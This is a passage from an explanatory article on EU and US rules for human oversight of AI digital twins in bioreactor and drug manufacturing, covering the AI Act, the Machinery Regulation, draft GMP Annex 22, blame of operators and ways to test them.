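For the bioreactor, the provider would have to tell operators that the twin relies on the pump's counter and so cannot detect when the pump delivers too much. A stop function that shut everything down would cut off the cells' oxygen, so a safe state probably means that the simple controllers keep running while the operator sets the feed.

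The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer, the company using the system, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to support them. The company must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and inform workers before using it. If the company has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend use and notify the provider and the authorities. It must also ensure the relevance of the input data it controls, which at the bioreactor would include the pump's count.

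These two articles cover authority, information and skill, but do not mention time. "Effective" oversight should imply enough time to act, but the provider of the overheating reactor's twin could still cite a working override button as evidence of compliance, even though the operator could not use it in time.

Neither article applies yet. For now, the Act's main rule on operators' skill is a general duty to support employees' knowledge of AI. The duty was stricter until July 2026, when companies had to ensure, as far as they could, that employees had a sufficient level of knowledge. Companies now only have to take supportive measures, and the Act states that they need not guarantee any particular level. A short course that employees don't have to pass would probably meet this duty.

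### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The European Parliament and Council postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules for listed uses moved from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, and those for regulated products from August 2027 to August 2, 2028.

A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, and the exemption extends to later units of the same model. A supplier could sell one unit of a cooling twin in July 2028 and keep selling the same model unchanged for years under the exemption. It is unclear whether retraining a twin counts as a significant change. If it does, suppliers have a reason to avoid retraining outdated twins, and if it doesn't, a twin could stay exempt while gradually becoming quite different from the original.

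The Omnibus also removed machinery from the AI Act's direct oversight rules to avoid overlap with machinery law. By August 2, 2028, new requirements in the Machinery Regulation must reflect the AI Act's design rules, including Article 14. The list of provisions to carry over omits Article 26, so machine manufacturers will have to make oversight possible, but no equivalent AI rule will require the factory to assign oversight to a trained person with authority. General workplace safety law still requires employers to train their workers.

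The trade union federation industriAll Europe calls the move alarming, and Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe’s workers* argues that it leaves a temporary gap. The objection about timing is weak because the postponed AI Act rules would not have covered machinery before August 2028, though a gap will open if the Commission misses its deadline. The loss of Article 26 is a stronger objection because it could outlast the transition.

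### Machines that change after they are sold

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) replaces the current machinery directive on January 20, 2027. Some summaries give January 14, the original date, which was later officially corrected. The regulation covers most equipment with powered moving parts, which could include a bioreactor's stirrer and pumps.

The EU Machinery Regulation has special rules for machines with "self-evolving behaviour" that operate with some autonomy. The manufacturer must assess hazards from any intended changes in the machine's behaviour after sale that it can foresee. The machine must stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times to keep it safe. Software that performs a safety function must allow data on its safety decisions to be recorded, and the data must be kept for a year.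 Where relevant, the machine must also give operators information about its planned actions and the reasons for them. An independent body must assess machine-learning systems that perform safety functions.

For a twin that controls the feed, the "defined task" could be setting feed rates within the approved range. That would limit the damage from a bad decision, but the faulty pump would still deliver more than the set rate.

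The rules for self-driving vehicles in a plant are more specific. A remote supervisor must receive a complete and accurate view of the vehicle's operation and be able to stop it or move it to a safe position. This view gives the supervisor the information needed to intervene, which a stop button alone does not provide.

### Rules for making medicines

The EU's guide to good manufacturing practice already covers digital twins through Annex 11, on computer systems. According to European Pharmaceutical Review, the annex was last substantively updated in 2011 and was not written with machine learning in mind.

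A new Annex 22 to the EU's good manufacturing practice (GMP) guidelines would cover AI. The draft was part of the European Commission's *Stakeholders’ Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4*, which closed in October 2025. IntuitionLabs' *EU GMP Annex 22* (2026), a vendor's guide updated on October 19, 2026, still describes it as a draft, and no final version seems to have appeared since.

For critical uses, such as those that directly affect patient safety or product quality, the draft allows only models that stay fixed during use and always give the same output for the same input. It excludes generative AI, such as large language models, and models that keep learning. Many respondents wanted rules based on the risk of each use instead of bans on particular technologies, according to GMP Publishing's *European GMP Regulations*. The European Medicines Agency is reassessing the exclusions and planned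 a workshop on them for June 30 and July 1, 2026, according to GMP Publishing's *Annex 22*.

Under the draft Annex 22, a twin could control the feed in a critical process if engineers update and test it every few months, but not if it retrains itself every night. A twin that constantly re-estimates the heat transfer of a cooling jacket is harder to classify, because its equations stay fixed but its behavior changes. The draft covers only models trained on data, so a hybrid twin's neural network would fall under Annex 22 and its growth equations under Annex 11.

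Under the draft, a company may test a model less thoroughly because an operator makes the final decision using its output. In that case, the company must define the operator's responsibility, keep records, and monitor the operator's training and consistent performance as it would for any other manual process. Depending on the risk, the operator may have to review every output.

This part of the draft treats the operator's performance as something a company has to measure, but it also lets the company test the model less because a person will check it. The AutoCAMS students often failed at this kind of check, so the company should have evidence that its own check works before it reduces testing.

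The US Food and Drug Administration has no equivalent of Annex 22. In draft guidance on AI from January 2025, it proposed that companies match the evidence for a model to its risk. The risk depends on how much the model influences a decision compared with other evidence, and on how serious a wrong decision would be. A twin whose advice operators check against a scale and laboratory samples would therefore need less evidence than one that sets the feed on its own.

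Another FDA draft from the same month covers process models used in producing finished drugs. It advises manufacturers to combine a model with material tests or process monitoring instead of relying on the model alone. The agency had not found a process model that could verify that its own assumptions stayed valid throughout production. The draft does not directly cover an antibody still in the bioreactor, but the same reasoning applies there, for example to the film on the optical probe.

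### Blame without power

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that a person who oversees an automated system can become a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the overseer takes the blame for a failure, even if they had little control, and this protects the technology and the company behind it.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve stuck open, but a control-room light suggested that it had closed, because the light showed the command sent to the valve, not its position. The operators misjudged the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. Many early accounts blamed them, although the light had misled them.

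A law that requires a named overseer could make it more likely that operators are blamed for faults they had little chance of noticing. Suppose a bioreactor's operator accepts the digital twin's advice to cut the feed, and a faulty pump then ruins the batch. The log contains the operator's name, the time and the word "accepted". An investigator could end the inquiry there, even if the scale reading that would have revealed the fault was three menus away and six other alarms were sounding.

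Defenders of the AI Act can reply that it also imposes duties on the provider and the company using the system, which have more power than the operator. The operator's lack of power can be evidence that they breached those duties. If the screen hid the scale reading, the provider may have breached Article 14. If the operator had no training or could not change the feed, the company using the system may have breached Article 26.

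This reply works only if the duties are substantive. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that providers may treat a notice as enough to make operators aware of automation bias. A provider could add a message such as "The twin may be wrong" with almost no effort, then cite it after an accident as proof that the operator knew the risk. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the word "effectively" in Article 14 requires measures that actually reduce the bias.

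Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the EU AI Act places the duty concerning automation bias on the provider, while the deployer controls many of its causes, such as workload and training. For example, a provider cannot stop a plant from assigning twelve bioreactors to one operator. They think Article 26 can be read as giving deployers a similar duty, but the article doesn't mention automation bias or set any staffing level. A provider worried about liability might also display so many warnings about the twin's advice that operators reject good advice, and the plant would bear the consequences.

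Civil liability law offers operators some protection. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. If a defective twin injures someone, an operator's failure to catch the error doesn't reduce the compensation the twin's maker owes. But the directive doesn't stop an employer from disciplining the operator or entitle a company to compensation for a lost batch.

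### What would convince an inspector

An inspector at the bioreactor could ask for two kinds of evidence that the operator can oversee the twin.

| What the operator needs | Evidence on paper | Evidence from a test |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | A procedure that permits overrides | At 2 a.m., the operator switches the feed to manual without calling anyone |
| Information | A list of the readings on the screen | The operator finds the scale and counter readings and notices that they disagree |
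| Time | A target response time | A timed drill, from the alarm until the process responds |
| Skill | A signed training record | Replays of faults the operator has not seen before |

Existing rules for making medicines require trained staff, validated systems and records, but they don't specifically require a test of whether an operator can catch a digital twin's mistake. Documents alone would therefore probably satisfy most inspectors today. They are still useful because they can show whether an operator's account has permission to override the twin. Without that permission, even a skilled operator will fail.

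It would be hard to prove afterwards that automation bias had caused oversight to fail. Laux and Ruschemeier note that a single decision rarely shows bias, and that re-creating the situation as an experiment would be slow and expensive. They expect courts to rely on experts who review the conditions of oversight, for example by checking time stamps for suspiciously quick approvals. But a slow approval is weak evidence of careful oversight, since the operator may have looked at the readings without taking them in.

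Testing operators before an accident is easier. Suppose a plant wants to show that its operators catch more than 90% of a certain kind of twin error. If they caught exactly 90%, the chance of catching 29 in a row would be

$$0.9^{29}\approx0.047.$$

So 29 replays without a miss would be good evidence that the true rate is higher. With 12 operators, that is two or three each. If they miss one, the plant needs 46 replays in total. As in the screen tests, the plant should also include nights when the twin is right.

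The calculation assumes that the replays are independent and resemble real shifts. Operators who know they are being tested will probably check more carefully than usual, so the result is closer to an upper limit on their performance. The plant could reduce this problem by including the replays in longer simulator sessions where operators also have other work to do.

Drug regulators already expect staff in another part of the factory to pass a practical test. Before working unsupervised in the cleanest areas for filling sterile medicines, staff must take part in a successful trial run that uses a nutrient liquid instead of the drug. The run fails if microbes grow in the containers, regardless of training records. American nuclear operators must also pass an annual operating test to keep their licenses.

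A similar rule for twins would cost money, and a badly designed one could again shift blame for the system's failures onto operators. If 10 of 12 operators miss the same fault, retraining those 10 is unlikely to be the best remedy. An inspector should ask to see what the plant changed about the twin, the screen or the staffing, and how the operators did when they tried again.
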